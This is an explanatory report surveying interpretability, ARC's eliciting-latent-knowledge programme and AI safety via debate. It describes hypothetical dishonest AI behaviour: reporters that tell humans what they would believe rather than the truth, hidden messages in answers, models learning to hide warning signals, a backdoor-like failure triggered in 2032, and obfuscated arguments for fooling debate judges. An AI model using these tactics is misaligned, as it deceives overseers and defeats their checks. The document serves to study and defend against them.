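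Gao's main evidence is OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, which researchers train with most weights set to zero so that each unit has few connections to explain. The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John has more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500, and it leaves out the MLP layers. Gao reports that in a weight-sparse model, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain a behaviour of similar complexity. To test such a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with average values from general text. He says a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

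The comparison is uneven because the new circuits come from models built to be simple. Gao admits this and guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models. He also says that weight-sparse training cannot itself scale to the largest models, that randomly chosen parts of these networks are much harder to interpret than the selected circuits, and that stricter tests of a circuit exist. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in that series, which might teach researchers how to handle the next model. Google DeepMind had seen no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to build at the frontier.

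Commenters on Gao's post argued for both positions. One said that no person could hold enough detail to understand a large model fully, and that answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If the aim is only a better-supported answer, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. Another defended the ambitious programme, arguing that pragmatic methods find a warning signal and act on it, and that training can then teach the model to hide the signal. On this view, understanding where the signal comes from would let developers correct the cause. DeepMind's team acknowledge a related danger, that a proxy task can stop tracking the real goal. They give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie, and they propose to keep checking the proxy and replace it when necessary.

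The two camps differ less about research practice than their papers' titles suggest. DeepMind's team call reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao agrees that researchers need measurable feedback. He would measure whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour, while they would ask what it is useful for. They also differ on timelines. DeepMind's team want results within about ten years and give special weight to scenarios where AGI arrives in two to five, whereas a defender of the ambitious goal thought an agenda promising if it could succeed with ten years of work, perhaps including much AI labour. DeepMind's evidence against SAEs is good, but it counts only indirectly against weight-sparse models, which don't depend on them. Gao has shown that purpose-built models can have small circuits, but not that researchers can recover such circuits from deployed models.

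### The position in late 2026

The DeepMind team shortened its roadmap by changing its goal. It no longer has to deal with error nodes and interference weights to reach that goal. Both still limit attribution graphs, and anyone who wants a complete account of a model still has to deal with them.

Anthropic's researchers continue to work on both tracks. *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, June 2026) describes using latents to investigate worrying transcripts and, in some cases, to build attribution graphs. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes this research, the company has also introduced HeadVis, a tool for examining what an attention head does across many kinds of text.

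On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the summary on RSS Parrot's mirror of the company's research feed, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Shi and colleagues add in their September 2026 survey that a small part of a concept's direction, measured by variance, accounted for much of its effect on the output. If that holds generally, the share of variance an SAE explains may be a poor guide to what it has missed. Nobody had yet measured how much of the influential part an SAE preserves, and Shi and colleagues call for a replication on open models.

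The survey also reviews fifty open questions from the 2022 toy-model paper and the parts of Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 agenda that concern superposition. It counts two as answered positively, six as answered negatively, 31 as partly answered, eight as still open, and three as needing to be restated before they can be answered. The positive answers are that researchers can run dictionary learning on the largest models and that one version of the toy model has an exact solution. One of the negative answers is that dictionary learning doesn't reliably recover a model's own directions. These verdicts are one group's reading of results from particular settings, and a negative verdict doesn't rule out a better method.

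Shi and colleagues found no independent audit of attribution graphs comparable to those of SAEs. They propose testing whether a trained transcoder predicts the effects of new interventions better than a random one that reconstructs equally well, with attention and errors handled the same way for both.

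## Eliciting latent knowledge and its growing list of counterexamples

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a model to report what it knows, whereas interpretability researchers try to read that knowledge from its activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, set out the ELK problem in December 2021. ARC's researchers worked on it almost entirely on paper. They would propose a way to train an honest model, look for a case in which the method would fail, and start again with a new proposal.

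### A diamond and two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage humans like. Many sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. Some would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look just as good.

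The predictor could hardly forecast the false picture without somehow representing the tampering. ARC therefore wants to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans would train it on cases simple enough to judge and hope it also answers honestly in harder ones.

To see what training might produce instead, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who knows the values of a few variables can use it to work out how likely different values of the others are. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location. A direct translator, the reporter ARC wants, would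 search the points for the diamond and convert the result into the human's terms. A human simulator would use only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person watching would believe.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | "Present" | "Present" |
| Theft in plain view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft behind a false picture that no human could detect | Diamond | "Gone" | "Present" |

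Humans can reliably label only the cases where there is no theft or the theft is visible, and the two reporters give the same answers in those cases. Both therefore have the same training loss, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is not guaranteed to find the translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

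### Why one failure is enough

ARC calls its procedure a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both parts. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a test case that specifies how the predictor works internally and how humans label the data. The builder says which reporter the strategy should find in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder may reply that the case is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

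The breaker's counterexample counts only if the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a question it understands, despite having latent knowledge of the correct answer. This allows questions such as whether a diamond is missing, but rules out philosophical puzzles such as whether a chair is still the same chair after someone has replaced it piece by piece.

The breaker doesn't have to show that the test case is likely. ARC wants a strategy that works however training shapes the predictor, so a single conceivable counterexample rules it out. Engineers normally weigh a failure by its probability, but Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on human-level AI may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expect the worst case to be quicker to study, because they can reason about very simple predictors instead of messy real ones.

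A strategy also has to be competitive, meaning it adds little to the cost of training the predictor. Otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it.

### Better labels

The baseline strategy, training on easy questions, fails because it can produce a human simulator. Every later strategy therefore had to make training more likely to produce a translator instead.

One idea was to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans, and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training.

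A reporter could instead simulate a more careful human who checks all hundred. In training, this reporter would be wrong only when the predictor had also missed the tampering, and the translator would be wrong in those cases too. Later, the AI might exploit an effect in transistors that no human knows about, and the simulated human would miss it. This repeats the earlier counterexample with a more careful human, but it established that the labels have to draw on knowledge humans don't already have.

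AI assistants might supply that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this would not be enough, even if methods such as debate produced honest and capable assistants, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than science does. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. If teaching humans everything the predictor knows takes much more computation than training the predictor, the strategy isn't competitive. The bad reporter again simulates a human, in this case the best-informed one that the available computation allows. Unlike before, the counterexample depends on the limit on computation.

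To avoid the work of the scientific process, ARC considered imitative generalization, which searches directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let humans predict best. But the best net might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Humans would then make excellent predictions without being able to say what the predictions were about. ARC calls this problem an ontology mismatch, and the task of matching the net's concepts to human ones ontology identification. This task is a new requirement, because even a perfect search for knowledge would not meet it.

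Ontology identification seems to have been an unanticipated subproblem for Christiano's own agenda. He had started from the fear that training would produce an AI with goals of its own, and had turned to imitative generalization to learn what such an AI knows without building it. Ontology identification then emerged as the most obvious difficulty. This account is his recollection, not a plan from before the discovery. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had called similar problems central over the previous ten years. They were unsure how much of ELK ontology identification covered, and estimated that it made up between 5 and 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

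### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Better labels could not settle the matter alone, so Christiano and colleagues turned to how the reporter computes its answers. Training would minimise

error on questions + *λ* × penalty

with *λ* playing the same part as in an SAE's loss. The translator and the simulator make the same errors, so training should choose whichever has the smaller penalty. The task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

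Penalizing complexity looked like a promising way to favor a translator over a simulator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans think, while a translator only has to say where each human concept lies in the predictor. But the human model has a fixed size, and the predictor can grow. Suppose the simulator needs 10 million parameters, and the translator needs one for every thousand variables in the predictor. The translator is simpler when the predictor has a billion variables, because it needs only 1 million parameters, but at 100 billion variables it needs 100 million and the penalty favors the simulator. A strategy therefore has to work however large the predictor becomes.

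A penalty on computation time seems to face the same objection, since even trivial work on each of 10¹³ variables adds up. But the translator can look up the result of inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator must do its own. The breaker therefore also has to assume that the human's inference problems in training are easy enough for the simulator to solve with a fixed amount of computation. A cleverly chosen dataset with harder problems might break this assumption, but problems that are too hard don't help, because neither reporter could decode an encrypted message. ARC left the idea open.

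ARC also considered penalizing a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. This penalty relies on the order in which the predictor works. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, and the simulator needs that footage. If a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, whereas the simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the rip will appear on camera.

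In the counterexample, a thief first tries to tamper perfectly with the camera and will steal the diamond only if that succeeds. After the tampering, the diamond may or may not be stolen, but no human will believe it is gone either way. A reporter that answers "present" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that the human will think so needs to read less than the translator. This was a new kind of failure because it depends on the order of events rather than on size.

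A translator also works with only one predictor. It might rely on the 38th and 187th variables being equal whenever the diamond is in the room, and a predictor with different variables would make its answers nonsense. A simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. The breaker replies with a simulator that memorises the intended predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other. Memorising is easy if the predictor is simple to describe. An earlier counterexample needed the predictor to be huge, so the breaker now needs one that is both huge and simple to describe, such as a simulation of very many atoms that obey a few laws.

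The last penalty was for inconsistency. Tampering might occur in two nearly identical situations but be visible to a human in only one. A reporter that reports it only in that one looks suspicious. But a bad reporter could still pass whatever consistency checks humans can apply. Christiano and colleagues support this with the argument they had used against the time penalty. The effort needed to pass the checks depends mostly on the human's model, so for a large enough predictor, passing them may still take less effort than translation. They call the argument "very far from watertight".

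By the end of 2021, all the strategies had failed, though some less badly than others. ARC had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any penalty that favours the translator, and it now had several that did so in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What 197 proposals added

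ARC then offered outsiders prizes for playing the builder. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that the known counterexamples could not defeat, so that the breaker had to specify something new. A strategy could win $50,000 if ARC hadn't considered it and it either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave 8 of them a total of $70,000.

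The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the deadline in mid-February 2022. Its *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. ARC answered the proposals in groups, and the table gives its replies to the main groups.

| Proposal | How a dishonest reporter could still win | Further assumption |
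|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | It uses the state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the footage | None |
| Penalise reporters that would help predict human behaviour | It scrambles its simulation so that no one can reuse it | None |
| Reward answers that help a second AI | It hides messages in answers that humans can't check | The footage leaves enough facts open to carry messages cheaply |
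| Require similar answers for similar states | It simulates a human, which may be the smoother option | A small change in the state can mean a large change in the world |
| Penalise reading many activations | It reads just enough to know what the human will believe | Almost the same as for the order of computation |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The compressed state records what a human would believe | A cheap shortcut to a good compression exists |
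| Train reporters for a series of gradually better predictors | It adds a simulator when the predictor gains a new way of predicting | The ways of predicting have no intermediate steps between them |

ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed without a substantial new assumption. Of the 29 winning entries that ARC lists by name, 16 proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI. A translator's answers should be useful because they contain real information about the world. But a reporter can also pass information through its choice of words, or through its answers about things nobody can see, such as the far side of the moon. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the wording and checking that the answers were consistent. ARC replied that wherever tampering is possible, the footage does not settle some facts, including whether anyone has tampered.

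Many machine learning researchers hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest, because each update is small. In ARC's counterexample, a gradually improving predictor slowly shifts its weight from one way of predicting to another. An honest reporter must learn a complete new translation as soon as the second way appears, while it still barely affects the predictions. Simulating a human for that part may take less computation, and the resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

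ARC said that several entries contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered. It had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

### From answers to explanations

No penalty had reliably picked out the translator. The next approach didn't need one, because it only involved checking whether a prediction came about in the normal way. An appendix to the 2021 report had already loosened the goal like this. If someone replaces a person on camera with a double, ARC only needs to know that the usual explanation, that the same person is still there, is false. The AI doesn't have to describe how the swap happened.

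In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers collect cases in which they trust that the diamond is safe and find an explanation of why the predictor expects to see it. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. If the camera will show a diamond because of a false picture, the explanation shouldn't fit, and the case counts as an anomaly. Mark Xu described the underlying worry on the podcast AXRP (2023). If an AI has killed nobody in training, that is some reason to think it won't kill later, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will act the same way outside training.

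This approach needed a definition of "explanation" precise enough for an algorithm to use, which nobody had. The 2021 report did not include this step. It mentioned distinguishing the reasons why the two reporters look consistent, but only as one of several directions, and warned that this would probably run into old philosophical problems. In 2022 ARC released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which addresses a problem ARC called "currently central to our approach" to ELK. By this report's definition, the need for a theory of explanation is the clearest unanticipated subproblem in the agenda.

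A mathematical proof would be an explanation, but proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. A heuristic argument is weaker. It estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent, and revises the estimate when someone points out a connection. For example, a circuit takes three fair coin tosses, A, B and C, with heads counting as true, and outputs 1 if "A or B" and "A or C" both hold. Each condition holds with probability 3/4, so the independent estimate for an output of 1 is 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.56. The true probability is 0.625, because both conditions hold if A is heads (probability 1/2) or if A is tails and B and C are both heads (probability 1/8). The argument that explains the difference is that both conditions depend on A.

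ARC has described its aim in this period as combining mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the practice of proving that a program behaves as specified. Its explanations differ from those in most interpretability research because no human needs to understand them. An explanation may be as large and obscure as the network, so long as an algorithm can use it.

Jacob Hilton drew the resulting programme as a diagram in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). By then, ELK was one of two central subproblems, alongside alignment robustness, which means that a model stays aligned on inputs unlike those in its training. Some arrows in the diagram lead from subproblems that ARC would have to solve together, and others from alternatives, only one of which ARC would need to solve. Adding a subproblem to such a roadmap lengthens it if the subproblem is required, but may shorten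 it if the subproblem offers another route.

### Estimating what sampling misses

A theory of explanation is hard to test without a task on which a good explanation should help, and estimating the probability of rare outputs provided such a task. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be too rare for random tests to find, yet become common once the world changes. Hilton's team tried several estimation methods on small transformers with one to four layers, and he argued that methods that look inside the model are more promising than those that don't.

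Eric Neyman's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) made the comparison with random sampling the centre of the agenda. If a catastrophe has a small probability *p*, the average over *N* random inputs has an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*, so the typical error is smaller than *p* only if *N* is greater than about 1/*p*. Suppose researchers discover from a model's structure that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. They can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling alone would need about 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take over 30,000 years at a million inputs a second.

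ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowledge of structure never does worse than sampling. For every network there should be a fairly short explanation that lets an estimator satisfy

average squared error ≤ *ε*² × variance of the output

in no more time than it takes, up to a constant factor, to run the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs. Running the network on that many inputs and averaging would give exactly this error. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which Neyman defines only loosely. It has to deduce its answer from the structure and may not assume that the inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. Suppose the structure suggests that a network's average output is 0. There are 1,024 possible inputs, and the estimator tries 100 and gets 1 every time. Sampling would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/1,024, or about 0.1,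 until someone gave it an explanation of the pattern.

The goal is only to match sampling because some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, and its average output is 0.49 instead of the expected 0.5. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. An explanation might show that only the first 10 bits matter, so the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. But if the remaining difference is due to chance, there is nothing more to explain, and an estimator with time for only 512 combinations will do just slightly better than sampling. Neyman expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

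The first version of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply state the right answer and the estimator could copy it. ARC's remedy is to require good answers to so many randomly chosen questions about the network that a short explanation couldn't list all the answers.

Knowing that an explanation exists is also useless if nobody can find it. A stronger version of the principle therefore says that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute. If so, safety would roughly double the compute needed for training, which Neyman thinks is a small sacrifice.

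By late 2025 ARC had estimators that matched sampling on several mathematical problems and, it believed, on multilayer networks with random weights. It had also made substantial progress on a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. One of the solved problems is to estimate the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of several randomly placed planes at once. These results are an advance, but they mostly don't involve the step that worries ARC. An untrained network has no learned structure to explain, and Neyman notes that the plane problem needs no explanation.

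The 2025 plan also set aside the difficulty that ELK had started from. In Neyman's scheme, a separate detector decides which of a model's outputs are catastrophic, and the estimator measures how often they occur. A model smarter than the detector may learn to fool it, in which case even an accurate estimate could be of the wrong quantity. Neyman acknowledges this problem but mostly leaves it for later.

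### ARC's position in 2026

In 2025 the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi identified another missing step in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited room, so the algorithm that builds it must decide how much room to give each part of the model's behaviour, much as a sparse autoencoder divides its latents among features. Matolcsi argued that this "capacity allocation" was crucial to explaining anything interesting, and that nobody knew how to do it. According to a later reply on ARC's behalf, ARC had no clear view of the matter in 2025, but the problem has probably gone away. ARC now imagines a family of estimators with different computing budgets instead of one, and this version doesn't seem to need capacity allocation. If the reply is right, the roadmap lost a required step within about a year because the theory changed, without anyone solving the problem.

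Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) sets out the current plan. ARC would monitor a model during training to detect structure as it forms, convert that structure into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to judge the model's safety on a specified range of inputs. Winer says much of what ARC now considers central appears in neither the 2024 overview nor Matolcsi's posts. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique from the same year, describes the programme as having five parts. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks.

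Christiano published *Returning to ARC* in the summer of 2026, when he came back as executive director. He describes the agenda as two bets. The first, which he thinks very likely to be right, is that every computational behaviour has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This can't be compared with his 50% estimate from 2021, because that was the chance that a solution to ELK exists.

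Christiano now expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the tiny ones in its AlgZoo collection would be "a huge milestone". Another commenter claimed to have explained several of these, including one with 432 parameters, but the code was private. Christiano thinks that if the bet fails, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

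### Did the problem grow?

A successful ELK strategy has to survive all the counterexamples from 2021 and 2022 together, and almost every new idea led the breaker to add another. This can make the problem look as if it grew faster than anyone could solve it. By the end of the contest, a strategy had to handle a predictor that might be enormous yet simple to describe, might store its knowledge in unpredictable places, and might switch abruptly between ways of making predictions.

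But a counterexample that rules out a strategy doesn't by itself add a step to the plan. Nearly all of these counterexamples involve the same bad reporter, the human simulator, in different forms. The breaker also needed stronger assumptions as the strategies improved, which suggests that the remaining failures were getting more specialised. If new obstacles had been turning up at a steady rate, 197 proposals should have exposed far more than the handful that ARC reported. That small number is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entrants had all read the same report and were designing their proposals around its counterexamples.

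The other reading is that the method found failures quickly, before anyone spent years on experiments. Christiano and colleagues argued that they could test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. The contest supports their claim about speed, since ARC received and answered more ideas than any laboratory could have tried, for $274,000 in prizes. Many of the failures also would not have shown up in experiments on the models of 2022, which were too weak to deceive people in such ways.

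The speed of the rejections doesn't show that they were right for real systems. ARC says its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A penalty on computation time might work well on every network anyone will ever train and still be rejected in the game. ARC didn't measure how often this happens, and doing so would be hard before models are capable enough for the difference to matter.

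The failures in the contest and the strategies before it are still better seen as ones that took little effort to find, but that doesn't explain what came later. Through the builder-breaker game, ARC quickly found that particular reporters could be dishonest. It had little warning from the game that it would need a theory of explanation, or that finding explanations might be harder than defining them. ARC learned about those steps by trying to build the theory, which took years.

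## Debate and arguments whose errors cannot be found

Debate has much the same aim as ELK. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue over a question in front of a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

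The judge never has to examine the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one debater writes a large change to a program and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without reading the program.

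Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Without a debate, a judge with limited time can settle questions whose answers have short proofs, a class called NP. With a debate, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

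A board game illustrates the advantage of debate. Suppose two players make ten moves each, with ten options per move. A proof that the first player can force a win needs a reply to every sequence of the second player's moves, which makes ten billion lines of play. But if both players are perfect, a judge only has to watch one game to learn who can force a win.

The theorem depends on Irving and colleagues' assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose a claim rests on two subclaims, each of those on two more, and so on for 20 levels. There are about a million claims at the bottom, and a debate reaches one of them. If only one is false, the honest debater has to pick the right branch 20 times in a row to reach it. With unlimited computing power, it always can.

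"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which agents competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the paper says that whether debate works in practice depends partly on facts about humans, and it proposes further experiments to find out.

### Debates between people

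*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The judges were online workers who had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them.

Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team changed the rules in response.

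| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true claims that gave a false impression | Each round includes the question of which answer the claims support |
| Changed the meaning of a word later on | The opponent can cross-examine a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement |
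| Returned to the same question endlessly | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated its confidence | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The team could not save a copy of a human debater, so for cross-examination it brought in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

The scoring rule can determine whether the honest debater wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it had given to what turned out to be true. The dishonest debater then scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but 5.3 lower when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 lower.

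### One false step in a hundred

These changes did not help with another kind of argument. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with 100 subclaims that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know there is an error, but neither can tell which subclaim is false. If the honest debater challenges a subclaim at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Stating probabilities doesn't help, because the honest debater can only say that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true.

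Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with 100 true subclaims. A dishonest opponent can also claim that there is an error somewhere but that it can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and any step the judge checks is almost certain to be correct. In the first argument, where one of the 100 subclaims is false, the judge would have to check 50 of them to have even a 50% chance of finding it. If each subclaim rests on 100 more, the false step is one in 10,000.

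Barnes and Christiano call the first kind an obfuscated argument and give a simple recipe for constructing one. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second claim is false. The debater then defends the first claim in the same way, by picking an uncertain statement B and claiming that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. The debater does the same for the second claim. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each looks about 99.2% likely to be true.

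Number theory has a natural example of an obfuscated argument. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a very large number, is the product of smaller ones, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest debater who always knew which to challenge could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They were more worried about the physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied, and these arguments looked like honest ones.

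The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so their evidence consists of examples rather than a success rate. A reader suggested that the honest debater could respond by starting a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The researchers replied that an expert may recognise a bad approach from having solved many similar problems, and may have no step-by-step reason to offer a judge.

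Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by leading a judge through small parts of it. They had used cross-examination to extend the 2018 theorem to questions whose proofs are exponentially long. They now concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions with a proof that the debaters could write out and a checker could verify in reasonable time. Complexity theorists call this class of problems MA.

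Researchers had partly foreseen the obstacle but underestimated it. The 2018 theorem stated its assumption openly, and Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might be computationally infeasible. The new finding was that people could exploit this in ordinary language, on one question after another. Obfuscated arguments also blocked the main goal of debate, which was to judge arguments too long to check in full by exploring only part of them.

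### Writing the whole argument out

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras first repaired the theorem for arguments that the debaters can write out in full. In the 2018 protocol, an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than answering the question requires. Their protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as it takes to work out the answer.

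*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up from June 2024, illustrates the method with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes instructions in plain language, some of which need human judgement, such as excluding clearly flawed studies. The first debater carries them out and writes down every step, including what it predicts a person would say about each study. The second points to one step it considers wrong, and a human checks only that step. If the work takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most *T* steps times a logarithmic factor, even if its opponent uses far more computation. The number of human judgements stays constant however large *T* is.

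Obfuscation fails here because the critic can go through every step, and each is simple enough to check. The method works only if the task breaks down into steps that people can judge and the debaters can write them all out. A reader of the 2020 update had similarly suggested that both sides write out their full arguments and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, but not for the enormous arguments that debate was meant to reach.

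A trained model may reach an answer in relatively few steps that people can't follow, while the version they could follow is impossibly long. If the model takes 1,000 steps and each needs 1,000 human-sized steps to justify, the full argument has a million steps. A two-stage debate would need only 2,000, because the first debater would expand only the step its opponent disputed. But the opponent has to know which step to dispute, so obfuscation is possible again.

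The 2024 follow-up explores a remedy for this. If the first debater claims to know that a number has no factors in some range, the second can multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the product. The second debater knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer. To use this trick generally, the second debater must be able to make up problems that look like the disputed one and whose answers it already knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making up even one solved example is infeasible. The follow-up leaves open which problems the trick would cover.

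### Prover-estimator debate

Four and a half years after the update on human debates, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol in which the honest side doesn't need to find the false step. The two debaters are a prover, who makes claims, and an estimator, who only says how likely they are to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
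2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims that should settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the agreed rules determine what answer to the question it implies.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round. In the last round a human judge supplies the answer instead of the random draw.

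In each round the prover's reward, which the estimator pays, is

reward = *w* × *s* × (*v* − *p*)

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the current question, and *v* is 1 if the answer from the draw or the judge is yes and 0 otherwise. The prover's verdict *s* is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight *w* grows each round. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

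In the argument with 100 subclaims, an estimator who suspects a hidden error can give a probability of 1/100 to each of the 100 combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true, but the conclusion has a 0% chance because every combination contains a false subclaim. The estimator has rejected the conclusion without saying where the error is. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, and the judge checks it, the prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero.

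The difficulty comes when all 100 subclaims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities dishonestly. An honest prover then gains 0.01 every time, but this is little compensation when the estimator has wrongly rejected the whole conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of changing from its true value. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and however the changes are related to one another,

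chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A small *ρ* means that little errors in the subclaims can't do much damage.

| The conclusion holds if | Subclaims | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support it, and two thirds do | Many | 4 |
| Most papers support it, and 50 of 99 do | 99 | 50 |
| Every step is true, and all are | 100 | 100 |

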